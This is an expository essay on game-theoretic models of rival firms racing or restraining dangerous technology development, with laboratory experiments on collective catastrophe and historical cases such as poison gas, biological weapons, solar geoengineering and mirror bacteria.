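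Mutual restraint is worth 3 in every round, or 3/(1 − δ) in total, where δ is the discount factor. An actor that breaks it gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, or 4 + δ/(1 − δ) in total. Restraint is at least as good if δ is one third or more. Breaking it gains the actor 1 now and loses 2 in each later round, so even a fairly impatient actor will hold back. The threat to race after a breach is believable because mutual racing is itself an equilibrium. This also means that two patient actors can race from the start, so patience does not guarantee restraint.

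The condition becomes stricter if cheating takes time to notice. If a rival finds out only after two rounds, δ must be at least 0.58, and after five rounds at least 0.80. A bigger prize also raises the threshold, to 0.78 if a lone racer gets 10 instead of 4. If racing alone can win the contest outright, there may be no later round in which to punish the winner. This is why repeated play explains restraint in the use or accumulation of weapons better than restraint in a race to invent one.

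A disaster that both would suffer strengthens the threat only slightly in this game. If every round in which somebody races has a 50 per cent chance of ending all future payoffs, the lowest δ that supports restraint falls from 0.33 to 0.28. Even if disaster were certain, it would fall only to 0.25, because the racer collects its payoff of 4 first. Danger restrains rivals more if they advance gradually, can stop before the disaster happens, and can see whether the other has stopped.

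### How far rivals go before they stop

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology at the same fixed speed. Either firm can stop development at any time and keep selling what it has built, but it can never restart. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's. The hazard rate of a disaster depends on how advanced the leading firm is, and it is zero once both firms have stopped. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

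When a firm's rival has already stopped development, continuing for another moment raises all the firm's future profits by some percentage but puts all of them at risk. The firm therefore continues as long as the growth rate of its profits is above the hazard rate. If further development adds 30 per cent a year to profits, the firm continues at a hazard rate of 0.2 a year and stops at 0.4.

This rule gives an upper bound on how far two rivals will go. A firm that is level with its rival and keeps wrongly assuming the rival is about to stop overestimates what it can gain by going on. The upper bound is the point where even this firm would stop. No equilibrium goes beyond it if each firm sees at once when the other stops. At that point, a firm whose rival had stopped would stop too, so either firm can stop without fear of being left behind.

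The lower bound is the point at which a firm would stop if its rival had made no progress, as a monopolist would. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a rival's progress never reduces the percentage gain from a firm's own progress, so the two firms never both stop before this point. If they stop between the two bounds, they do so at different times, and otherwise they stop together at the upper bound.

In one example, two firms split a market, and the one ahead gets the larger share. The hazard of disaster starts at 0.2 a year and grows by a factor of about 1.5 each year. With moderately strong competition for market share, the formulas give a lower bound of 1.9 years and a ceiling of 3.5 years on when the firms stop. The chance of disaster before then is about 44 per cent at the lower bound and 78 per cent at the ceiling. If being ahead did not affect market shares, both firms would stop after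 about one year, with a 22 per cent chance of disaster. Firms in this model do restrain themselves, but they may do so much later than anyone, including the firms, would want.

### Slow news and doubtful rivals

The ceiling depends on each firm seeing immediately that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that this news arrives after a random delay. Their main example uses a constant hazard of 1 a year, which means a 63 per cent chance of disaster in the first year. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate of 50 per cent a year, its rival's progress lowers them at 25 per cent a year, and firms discount future profits at 10 per cent a year.

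| Course of play | Value to a firm, in years of current profit |
|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 |
| Both race until disaster | 1.18 |
| It stops and its rival never does | 0.74 |

These payoffs have the same order as those of an assurance game, but a firm that stops first falls behind and remains exposed to the danger until its rival notices and stops too. In this example, stopping first is worth the risk if the rival takes less than 15 years on average to notice, and both firms then eventually stop in every equilibrium. If noticing takes longer, there is also an equilibrium in which they race until disaster. When the hazard is lower, the delay has to be shorter for stopping first to be worthwhile. At a hazard of 0.6 a year, it has to average under seven years.

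Even with faster news, each firm would rather be the second to stop, because it gains a little ground before it learns that the other has stopped. The firms can therefore go past the ceiling while each waits for the other. But firms gain little by waiting when news travels fast, and the expected overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in news.

So far each firm has known that the other is rational. Now suppose that either might be a firm that never stops. With an average delay of two years, the outcome depends on how likely each firm thinks its rival is to be rational.

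| Belief that the rival is rational | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below about 9% | Every equilibrium ends in disaster |
| About 9% to 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, or may race until disaster |
| Above about 17% | Rational firms may stop at once, and the chance that two of them never stop is limited (at most about 4% if the belief is 50%) |

In the middle zone, two rational firms can both stop at the start if each expects the other to, but neither will stop first in the hope that the other follows. In the top zone, stopping first can be worth the risk, so racing is harder to sustain.

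These thresholds are low because the technology in the example is so deadly that racing is worth almost nothing. A less dangerous technology might have a hazard of 0.1 a year. If a firm's profits grow at 8 per cent from its own progress and shrink at 4 per cent from its rival's, and the discount rate is 5 per cent, the same formulas give a single threshold of about 36 per cent. Firms therefore need more trust in each other to stop when the technology is less dangerous, although it may still be dangerous enough that both would be better off stopping.

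### Keeping pace with safety

A permanent stop is a lot to ask, especially if safety research might later make the next step acceptable. In a second model, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold marks the most advanced capability that existing precautions can handle. It rises at a steady speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is a hazard only when the leading firm is above the threshold, and it may grow with the distance. Pausing above the threshold does not end the hazard until the threshold catches up.

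Under the racing strategy, a firm always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on the firms' positions. Firms that are level with each other race up to the threshold and then advance with it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If one firm is behind, it races to catch up, while the leader does whatever is best for itself, which may be to let the other draw level.

Let a firm's profits grow at a rate α when it develops at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β when its rival does. Two firms that race together see their profits grow at α − β until a disaster. If they pace, their profits grow only at *g*(α − β), but without danger. With a discount rate of *r*, each unit of current profit gives

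- a value of 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace, and
- a value of 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ) if both race.

The effective hazard λ is the constant hazard rate at which racing from the threshold would be worth exactly as much as it is under the true hazard, which may rise as the firms go further. Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing if λ is at least (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth the firms give up by pacing.

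Suppose *g* is 0.5 and α − β is 0.1. Racing makes profits grow at 10 per cent a year and pacing at 5 per cent, so pacing is worth at least as much as racing once the effective hazard reaches 0.05 a year. With a discount rate of 15 per cent, pacing is worth ten years of current profit. Racing is worth 12.5 years at a hazard of 0.03 and 7.7 years at 0.08.

A second cutoff applies to a firm whose rival will race no matter what. If this firm is in the lead and slows to speed *g*, it gives up (1 − *g*)α of growth, so it gains by slowing for a while only if the hazard is above that amount. If α is 0.3 and β is 0.2, the two cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.15.

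| Effective hazard per year | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent joint pacing is not |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above 0.15 | Pacing is an equilibrium, and racing is not |

The firms respond only to current capabilities and the safety threshold, so pacing does not require them to remember who cheated. Fudenberg and Koh show that a grim trigger, which punishes cheating with permanent racing, sustains joint pacing under the same lower cutoff, at least when the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff.

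In the middle region, both firms prefer mutual pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead gets 0.345 per unit of current profit from racing. If it slows until its rival catches up, it gets 0.340 if the rival then keeps racing and, by the same formulas, 0.370 if the rival paces too. The leader therefore risks a small loss for a gain about five times as large, and slowing down is worth trying if it thinks the rival is more than about 17 per cent likely to join in. Some other examples would be less favourable, but firms may still be able to reach mutual pacing in a region with two equilibria.

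Firms also have to start pausing early enough. In the example with cutoffs of 0.05 and 0.15, if the hazard is 0.08 a year, two evenly matched firms will pause above the threshold only if safety needs less than about 2.3 years to catch up. If safety needs longer, the firms do better to keep racing, because waiting means too much lost growth and too much exposure to danger.

Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain. If the threshold for safe capability rises at 90 per cent of full speed instead of 50, the cutoffs fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.01 and 0.03, because the firms give up less growth. But research that only makes it less dangerous to exceed the threshold lowers the hazard and favours racing. Stafford and colleagues found a similar problem when a safety improvement tempted states to use a technology they had been avoiding.

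The best outcome for the firms is also not always the safest. Fudenberg and Koh find that in the middle region, if the firms are patient enough, there is an equilibrium that gives both of them more than pacing does. The firms take turns developing beyond the threshold, and each tolerates the other's turn because its own will come. This form of cooperation between rivals is more dangerous than pacing.

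### Hidden capabilities

All this assumes that a firm can see what its rival has built, but companies often develop a technology internally before they release it. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag, during which a new capability is invisible and brings neither profit nor danger. A firm that secretly develops at full speed can build a lead before its rival notices. The rival can respond by racing, but it cannot undo that lead.

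The longest lag that pacing can withstand depends on the hazard. With the same values as before (*g* = 0.5, α = 0.3, β = 0.2 and a discount rate of 15 per cent) and a constant hazard above the threshold, their formula gives these limits.

| Hazard per year above the threshold | Longest lag at which joint pacing survives |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | none |
| 0.06 | 1.0 year |
| 0.08 | 3.1 years |
| 0.10 | 5.8 years |
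| 0.12 | 9.6 years |
| 0.15 or more | any |

Half a year of secrecy is enough to break pacing if the hazard is below about 0.055, which is only slightly above the cutoff. At higher hazards, pacing can survive a good deal of secrecy, because a firm that took the lead would not keep it long enough to benefit. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, for instance to an outside evaluator working inside the company. But their model assumes that only released products are dangerous. If an unreleased system could cause a disaster, secrecy would hide that risk as well as the firm's progress.

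### What rivals should know about each other

This case for openness seems to conflict with the older race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, where knowing more about capabilities can make teams less careful. The results differ because teams in the older model learn only about capabilities and choose their level of safety once, so none can reward another for being careful. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm learns that its rival has stopped while it still has time to stop too.

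In practice, it is hard to observe a rival's restraint without also learning its strength. Firms in the pacing model check each other's speed by observing capabilities. The same information can do harm in the older model, but it helps here because firms can respond to it. If an inspector could confirm that a firm had paused without revealing how advanced it was, this would provide most of the benefit with less of the danger.

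When trust is very low, a modest improvement in monitoring could be worse than none. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which each firm thinks there is only about an 8 per cent chance that the other is rational. If news that one firm has stopped takes more than about 2.3 years on average to reach the other, two rational firms can still both stop at the start. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because each firm prefers to keep racing until it has proof that the other has stopped. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile and restraint is possible again.

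*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a dangerous capability. The warning lets defenders protect themselves and gives a rival a reason to be careful. But because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects, the warning also suggests that the rival is falling behind.

In Ding's numerical example, 70 per cent of laboratories with a dangerous finding are advanced, and a rival speeds up if it thinks the chance that the sender is advanced is above 60 per cent. If every finding were published, the rival would always speed up. When publication is voluntary, advanced laboratories report only 18 per cent of their findings because they have more to lose from being chased, while the others report 28 per cent. The chance that a published warning comes from an advanced laboratory is then exactly 60 per cent, and the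 rival speeds up about 61 per cent of the time.

The warnings still reduce the risk of an accident slightly in this case. A larger reward for reporting produces more warnings, but in the example it also makes the rival speed up every time, and the overall risk rises. Adding a confidential channel to defenders works better. Some advanced laboratories use it, and the rival speeds up after only 8 per cent of public warnings. Accident risk falls by more than six times as much, even though the confidential channel reaches fewer defenders. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates, but they are a reason to consider who receives information as well as how much of it there is.

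Ding shows that voluntary warnings always lower the risk of a shared accident if a laboratory's only reason to report is to avoid that accident. Because the laboratory would suffer from the accident too, it will not issue a warning if its rival's reaction is likely to do more harm than the defenders can prevent. Publicity and subsidies remove this safeguard by giving laboratories reasons to publish that are unrelated to safety.

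### Experiments with a shared catastrophe

Laboratory experiments offer some evidence on whether people hold back together when a common disaster threatens. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) put students in groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept what they had left. If it fell short, everyone lost their remaining money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the group.

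A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a successful group kept €20. The table compares this with what a player who paid nothing could expect to keep in a group that failed.

| Chance of losing everything | Kept after paying a fair share in a group that succeeds | Expected after paying nothing in a group that fails | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
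| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Greater danger produced more restraint, as the models predict. But half of the groups still failed at a 90 per cent risk, where success was worth five times as much as failure. The players could see each other's contributions but could not discuss a plan.

Communication seems to help a lot if everyone knows what is required. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, each member lost €15. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

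When the threshold was known to be 150 chips, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and in each of the other two a single player caused the failure by breaking a pledge. Knowing only that the loss would be between €10 and €20 made no significant difference. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, none of 20 groups avoided the loss. These groups proposed higher targets, about 166 chips instead of 150, but bought only about half as many chips as groups that knew the threshold. At least 98 per cent of players kept their pledges when the threshold was known, compared with about a fifth when it was not.

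A known threshold creates an assurance game, since one player's failure to contribute can cost every player €15. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* argues that the threat of catastrophe then enforces restraint, provided that avoiding it is worth enough. An uncertain threshold removes this effect. Once a group has bought 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. Each player gains €0.15 from that reduction, plus the usual €0.05 per chip. The ten players together gain €2 from a chip that costs €1, but the buyer gets only €0.20, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

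In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg predicted that collective action would succeed when uncertainty is small and fail when it is large, with a sharp dividing line between the two. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) summarises the results of Barrett and Dannenberg's test. The middle column shows the result of the calculation above for each range.

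| Threshold | Buyer's own gain from a €1 chip within the range | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 150 exactly | up to €15.05 for the last chip needed | 8 of 10 |
| 145 to 155 | €1.55 | 4 of 10 |
| 140 to 160 | €0.80 | 0 of 10 |
| 135 to 165 | €0.55 | 0 of 10 |
| 100 to 200 | €0.20 | 0 of 10 |

Groups succeeded only where a chip was worth more to its buyer than it cost, and even then they sometimes failed. An earlier ten-round game fits the same pattern. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2015) found that every group succeeded when the threshold was known, and that uncertainty about the threshold was generally harmful.

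Better information can arrive too late to restore cooperation completely. Hurlstone and his co-authors told groups of six at the start that the threshold could be anywhere between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some groups unexpectedly received a more precise estimate. Narrowing the range to within 10 per cent of the middle value encouraged cooperation and made catastrophe less likely, but not reliably. Narrowing it to within 30 per cent did not help. Still, according to their review, people contribute more towards avoiding an uncertain threshold than when there is no threshold.

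These results matter for pacing, which assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is, but they do not show that restraint always needs a known threshold. In *Racing to Ruin*, firms stop without having to know the exact point of disaster, because the hazard eventually outweighs their own gain from continuing. A large enough loss could have had the same effect in the experiment. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the other players had already brought the total to 100, an expensive chip would have paid off for its buyer if the loss were above €95 instead of €15. The players were students with small sums at stake, and they could not learn from a near miss, so the experiments are better evidence about incentives than about how often governments or firms would succeed.

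### More firms, different beliefs and harm to outsiders

Both of Fudenberg and Koh's models have two firms. The argument for the ceiling extends to more firms if everyone sees every stop immediately, because each firm that stops can count on another to follow, until all have stopped. With delays and doubts, a larger field is probably harder to stop, since a single firm that never stops keeps the others in danger. That would fit Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' finding that firms in crowded industries race at an expected loss, and Gan's result that one laboratory of three achieves little by slowing down alone.

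The worked example also assumes that the firms agree about the risk, but real developers often disagree. Suppose the true effective hazard is 0.08 a year, well above the example's cutoff of 0.05, and the firms' estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.03. Each firm then has a 16 per cent chance of thinking that racing is better for it than pacing. As in the unilateralist's curse, the outcome depends on the most optimistic firm, and the chance that at least one firm favours racing rises from 29 per cent with two firms to 82 per cent with ten.

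Firms may also wait if they have to learn about the hazard from experience. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that firms may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments at no cost to themselves, so too few enter the market. They also find that the opposite problem, deploying too early to gain a first-mover advantage, is more likely when the firms' technologies are similar.

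The most serious omission in both models is the harm to everyone outside the firms. A disaster costs the firms only their future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to support if firms also took account of the losses to society. In the worked example, the two firms race at an effective hazard of 0.04 a year, which counts as "low" risk because it is below their cutoff of 0.05. If that hazard stays constant, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent within ten years and 63 per cent within twenty-five.

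Suppose each of the two firms is worth $10 billion and a disaster would also do $1 trillion of damage to other people. Pacing would reduce the firms' combined growth by about $1 billion a year. A hazard of only 0.001 a year causes an expected loss of that size. Customers would gain from faster progress, which could justify accepting a higher hazard. But if those gains are small compared with the possible damage, firms that watch each other perfectly and trust each other completely could still race at fifty times the hazard that the public should accept.

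## Technologies that were delayed or given up

In theory, rivals can hold back without an agreement, but only under fairly demanding conditions. It is hard to count how often people have turned down a technology that tempted them, because they also drop inventions that do not work or that nobody wants, and neither is restraint. A case counts as restraint only if the technology was feasible, or informed people at the time thought so; the actor that turned it down stood to gain from it; and concern about harm, justified or not, was part of the reason.

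### Maas's survey

Matthijs Maas's survey on Verfassungsblog covers delayed and abandoned technologies from many fields besides nuclear weapons programmes. The reasons often had nothing to do with danger. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, then lost market share because buyers came to see petrol cars as more masculine. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early plan for a national computer network.

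Some of the weapons on Maas's list come closer to passing the test. The United States abandoned plans for nuclear-powered cruise missiles and several space-based missile defences, which Maas attributes to concern about risks and to treaty commitments. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, which would have scattered radioactive "death dust". Edward Teller's proposed 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, is a doubtful case. Much smaller bombs could already destroy any city, so it is unclear what a state would have gained from it.

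The motives for giving up a technology are also easy to misread. American flights that tried to make rain over Vietnam stopped in 1972, after newspapers had exposed them. Maas credits treaties with ending these attempts, but the convention against such warfare opened for signature only in 1977.

Maas suggests that actors are more likely to give up a technology on their own if developing it takes many steps, the payoff is uncertain, and there is nothing profitable to sell along the way. They are also more likely to give it up if one institution controls the work or if the public dislikes the technology. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI.

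### Benefits that nobody could collect

The research group AI Impacts looked for cases where an actor might have gained substantial value from a technology but held back because of potential harm to others. It studied three technologies: solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight; nuclear power; and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine or drug. The middle column of the table gives the rough values from its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

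| Technology | Value forgone | What the likeliest actor could have kept |
|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Nuclear power | $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year in some countries | Some of the money, but little of the value of better public health |
| Challenge trials for covid-19 vaccines | $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives | Probably little for a vaccine maker |

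AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) shows that countries differ widely on nuclear power. France gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. In the United States, increasingly strict safety rules helped make reactors begun in the late 1970s nine times as expensive as those begun in the 1960s, and construction of new ones nearly stopped. Italians voted against nuclear power after the Chernobyl disaster, and in 2011, after the Fukushima accident, 94 per cent of voters rejected a plan to return to it.

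Fear of harm clearly mattered in these decisions, but the restraint may have done more harm than it prevented. Closing half of Germany's reactors cost about $3.4 billion a year in operating expenses and climate damage, and led to 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The estimated benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was $0.2 billion a year.

Challenge trials are a similar case. Prindle Institute's *Medical Challenge Trials* cites an estimate that running them early in the pandemic would have brought vaccines one to eight months sooner and saved 720,000 years of life for each month gained. But an ethics board that approves a trial gets the blame if a volunteer dies, and hardly anyone blames it for deaths caused by delay. Only about 30 challenge trials begin each year, roughly 2 per cent of infectious-disease trials, according to PharmaVoice.

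The strongest reason to doubt all three cases, as AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* acknowledges, is that nobody could have captured much of the value. Pfizer or Moderna would have gained little by selling a vaccine two months earlier, because demand was not changing that quickly. A large country would keep at most about 1 per cent of the global benefit of geoengineering. Even for nuclear power, the savings depend on which fuel it replaces. Moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to cheaply built reactors would save $16 billion a year in direct costs, but moving it from natural gas would save almost nothing.

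This doubt seems largely right. An actor that ignores benefits to strangers needs no self-control to forgo them. Restraint may also weaken once an actor can keep the benefits. The Kleinman Center's *An Atomic Solution to AI's Energy Needs* describes how technology companies have turned back to nuclear energy to power AI data centres. Restraint over weapons is better evidence that actors resisted temptation, because a state that wins a war keeps much of the gain.

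### Missing records

Restraint could also be more common than it looks. Maas points out that people remember the weapons that appeared and the treaties that failed, but barely remember proposals that nobody built. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology was never viable.

Estimating how often people give up tempting and dangerous technologies requires a list of the ones they built as well as the ones they gave up, and nobody has compiled a list of the ones they built. Nuclear weapons are a partial exception, because researchers can check nearly every country. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds that most technologies face no ban, and that most of the evidence on global pauses comes from ones that have lasted about 50 years. Several of those pauses are still going on, so nobody knows how long they will last.

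### Poison gas

Gas killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War and injured about a million more. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned its use in war but not its manufacture, and many states that joined reserved the right to retaliate in kind. Governments expected gas attacks on cities in the next war, and Britain gave masks to nearly its whole population. The major powers had large stocks of gas during the Second World War, but the armies in Europe almost never used it.

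Fear of retaliation explains much of the restraint in using poison gas. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from 1937, both against opponents who could not reply in kind. Japan did not use gas on any scale against American forces, who could have retaliated with it. Germany had tabun and sarin, nerve agents far deadlier than anything the Allies had, but Hitler's advisers told him in 1943 that the Allies could probably make them too. This overestimate of a rival encouraged caution, whereas the one behind the missile gap drove a build-up.

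Gas was also less useful than it had been in the trenches. Soldiers now had good masks, and contaminated ground would have slowed an advancing army, especially Germany's, which relied on horses for much of its transport. By the time Germany was desperate enough to want gas, Allied bombers could have retaliated against its cities.

The evidence for a moral taboo against using gas is mixed. President Roosevelt disliked gas and promised in June 1943 that the United States would not use it first. Winston Churchill dismissed moral arguments against it and in July 1944 asked his military chiefs to study a gas attack on Germany, but they advised him that it would not help. A taboo can hardly explain German restraint, since the same government murdered millions of people with gas in its extermination camps. The best evidence for a taboo comes from the Pacific. By 1945 Japan had little means of retaliating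 against American troops, yet the United States did not use gas in its island battles, despite heavy casualties. But American planners were considering it for an invasion of Japan when the war ended.

Deterrence therefore seems to have mattered most, at least in Europe, and gas's limited usefulness made restraint easier. Keeping gas ready for retaliation still carried risks. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari sank an American ship carrying mustard gas bombs for that purpose, and the leak killed more than 80 servicemen and an unknown number of civilians. The pattern seen in Ethiopia and China continued in the 1980s, when Iraq used gas against Iranian troops and Kurdish civilians who could not reply in kind.

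### Biological weapons

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Tests over the Pacific had suggested that germs sprayed from aircraft could infect people across a very large area, so the programme was not a technical failure. Nixon warned that such weapons might cause global epidemics, so concern about harm was at least part of the stated reason.

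The United States also lost little by giving up biological weapons. Germs take days to work, depend on the weather and may spread to the side that releases them. The country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Its officials also worried that poorer states would learn from a working American design how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction. The decision passes the test, but the United States was only modestly tempted to keep the weapons.

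The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and soon afterwards expanded its own programme through Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that posed as civilian drug and vaccine research and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a Biopreparat director defected to Britain in 1989.

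Some Soviet participants later said they had assumed the American programme was continuing in secret. If so, the American renunciation failed to reassure the rival that mattered most. A country cannot easily prove that it has stopped, because a plant that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

Slow detection makes restraint harder to sustain in repeated play. The convention came into force in 1975, fourteen years before the defection. If each round of the earlier repeated prisoner's dilemma lasts a year and cheating stays hidden for fourteen rounds, the discount factor required for restraint rises from one third to about 0.92. A gas attack, by contrast, would have been obvious the same day.

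The convention may still have limited the number of programmes and made them harder to defend in public. AI Impacts notes that no country openly has one today. A country could still have one in secret, as the Soviet Union did.

### Solar geoengineering

The most discussed form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft to spread reflective particles in the stratosphere, much as large volcanic eruptions do. The geoengineering part of AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year, which many governments could afford. One government could therefore go ahead alone and decide how much geoengineering the whole world gets. The economist Martin Weitzman called this the "free driver" problem, in contrast to the free rider problem, in which some leave others to pay for something that benefits everyone.

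Suppose five countries would like the planet to be cooler by 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5 degrees, and each can produce any amount of cooling at almost no cost. The last country, the "free driver", sprays enough for 1.5 degrees. The others would prefer less, but they can only add cooling, so the result is a Nash equilibrium. The gaps between what the countries want and what they get add up to 4.5 degrees. The total would be 3.0 if nobody sprayed, and 2.1 if a majority vote settled on 0.5. The free driver can therefore leave the group worse off than having no technology. Nobody has to be mistaken, unlike in the unilateralist's curse, since countries may want different climates. Weitzman proposed setting the amount by a supermajority vote.

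The model leaves out how other countries might respond. The particles fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, so a free driver would have to keep flying for decades from bases that other countries could see, sanction or attack. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (Salata Institute, 2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to seize control of the climate. AI Impacts reaches a similar conclusion by considering who might try. A coastal city could protect itself about as cheaply with levees. An oil company would gain little and might lose access to important markets. The remaining candidates are large countries, and none of them has tried.

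AI Impacts thinks geoengineering was held back mainly because scientists and environmental groups discouraged the research a government would want to see first. Many scientists worried that a technical fix would weaken efforts to cut emissions, a concern the climate scientist Jessica Wan describes in *'It's extremely controversial'* (O'Callaghan, 2026). Researchers published only one or two papers a year on the subject until 2006, when an essay by the Nobel-winning chemist Paul Crutzen broke the taboo. By 2009, they were publishing more than 50 a year.

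Outdoor geoengineering experiments remained rare. AEI's *The Promise of Geoengineering* recounts that a Harvard team planned a balloon flight in Sweden for 2021, but opponents stopped it, including the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous Saami peoples. In 2024 the city council of Alameda, California, unanimously rejected tests of a sea-salt spray for cloud-brightening research. The scientists had said the amounts were too small to affect local weather. According to Naked Capitalism's *Geoengineering Could Alter Global Climate. Should It?* (2024), one person at the meeting complained that the scientists had avoided public scrutiny until the project was already running.

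This opposition can sustain itself, because critics object that nobody has shown the method to be safe, and blocking experiments prevents anyone from showing it. Another, simpler explanation for the lack of deployment is that a government loses little by waiting, since the particles would act within months or a few years and the worst harms of warming are still to come.

Private companies have begun to test the norm. In 2022 the American start-up Make Sunsets released sulphur dioxide from balloons in Mexico without asking the government, which then announced a ban on such experiments. Tennessee and Florida have since passed bans too. Stardust, a more serious venture, has raised $75 million to develop reflective particles and hopes to sell to governments (Young, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*, 2026). In October 2026 more than 250 people attended a three-day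 meeting in Reykjavik on deliberately intervening in the climate, which Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) takes as a sign that the field is becoming more public. Only a few years earlier, hundreds of researchers had signed a call to end public funding for solar geoengineering research. Kushnir (2026), in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement*, argues that engineered particles could help to build the measuring tools that any decision would need.

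Scientists' disapproval effectively restrained research while researchers depended on public grants, but it has much less influence on investors. Stardust still needs a government to buy its product, so governments decide whether it is used. So far solar geoengineering has only been delayed, and the temptation to use it will grow as the planet warms.

### Mirror-image bacteria

Many biological molecules can take two forms that mirror each other like a left and a right hand. Living things build their DNA and proteins from only one of the two. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has yet made, would use the opposite form throughout. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) warned against creating one. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might respond only weakly to a mirror bacterium, and the viruses that normally kill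 bacteria could not infect it. It could then spread through many ecosystems and kill people, animals and plants. Built-in safeguards would not solve the problem, because someone else could later engineer them away.

Some of the 38 authors had long hoped to create mirror bacteria, and most had doubted the danger at first. Public funders had shared the ambition. The US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million in 2019 for work towards synthetic mirror cells, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025).

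The temptation to build mirror bacteria was small, though. Drugs made from mirror molecules may last longer, but chemists can produce these molecules without the bacteria. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, contrasts mirror bacteria with nuclear weapons, which gave their owners a strategic advantage. Experts also think the ability to make mirror bacteria is 10 to 30 years away, so the case does not yet meet the feasibility condition. It is better evidence of how quickly scientists can turn against a project while little depends on it.

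Their warning had results. Ireland (2026) reports in *Danger in the mirror* that several American funders have ruled out paying for work aimed at mirror life. One is Renaissance Philanthropy, the charity behind the Reykjavik meeting, so it supports one controversial technology and refuses another. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. By February 2026 no major scientific body had adopted one, and Britain's main public research funder had only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. *Mirror Life*, by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, calls for international guardrails well before anyone can create a mirror organism.

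Scientists now disagree mostly about which research to restrict. A mirror ribosome, the structure that would assemble mirror proteins, could simplify drug manufacturing, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Adamala and colleagues would leave research on individual mirror molecules unrestricted but stop the production of a full set of mirror genes or proteins. The danger is also uncertain. Computer simulations suggest that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but there is less evidence that the bacteria would escape the immune system. Researchers can test this safely without building mirror bacteria. GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026) adds that the recent campaign is associated with philanthropies concerned about existential risk. This association is a reason for independent tests, but it is not evidence that the warning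 is wrong.

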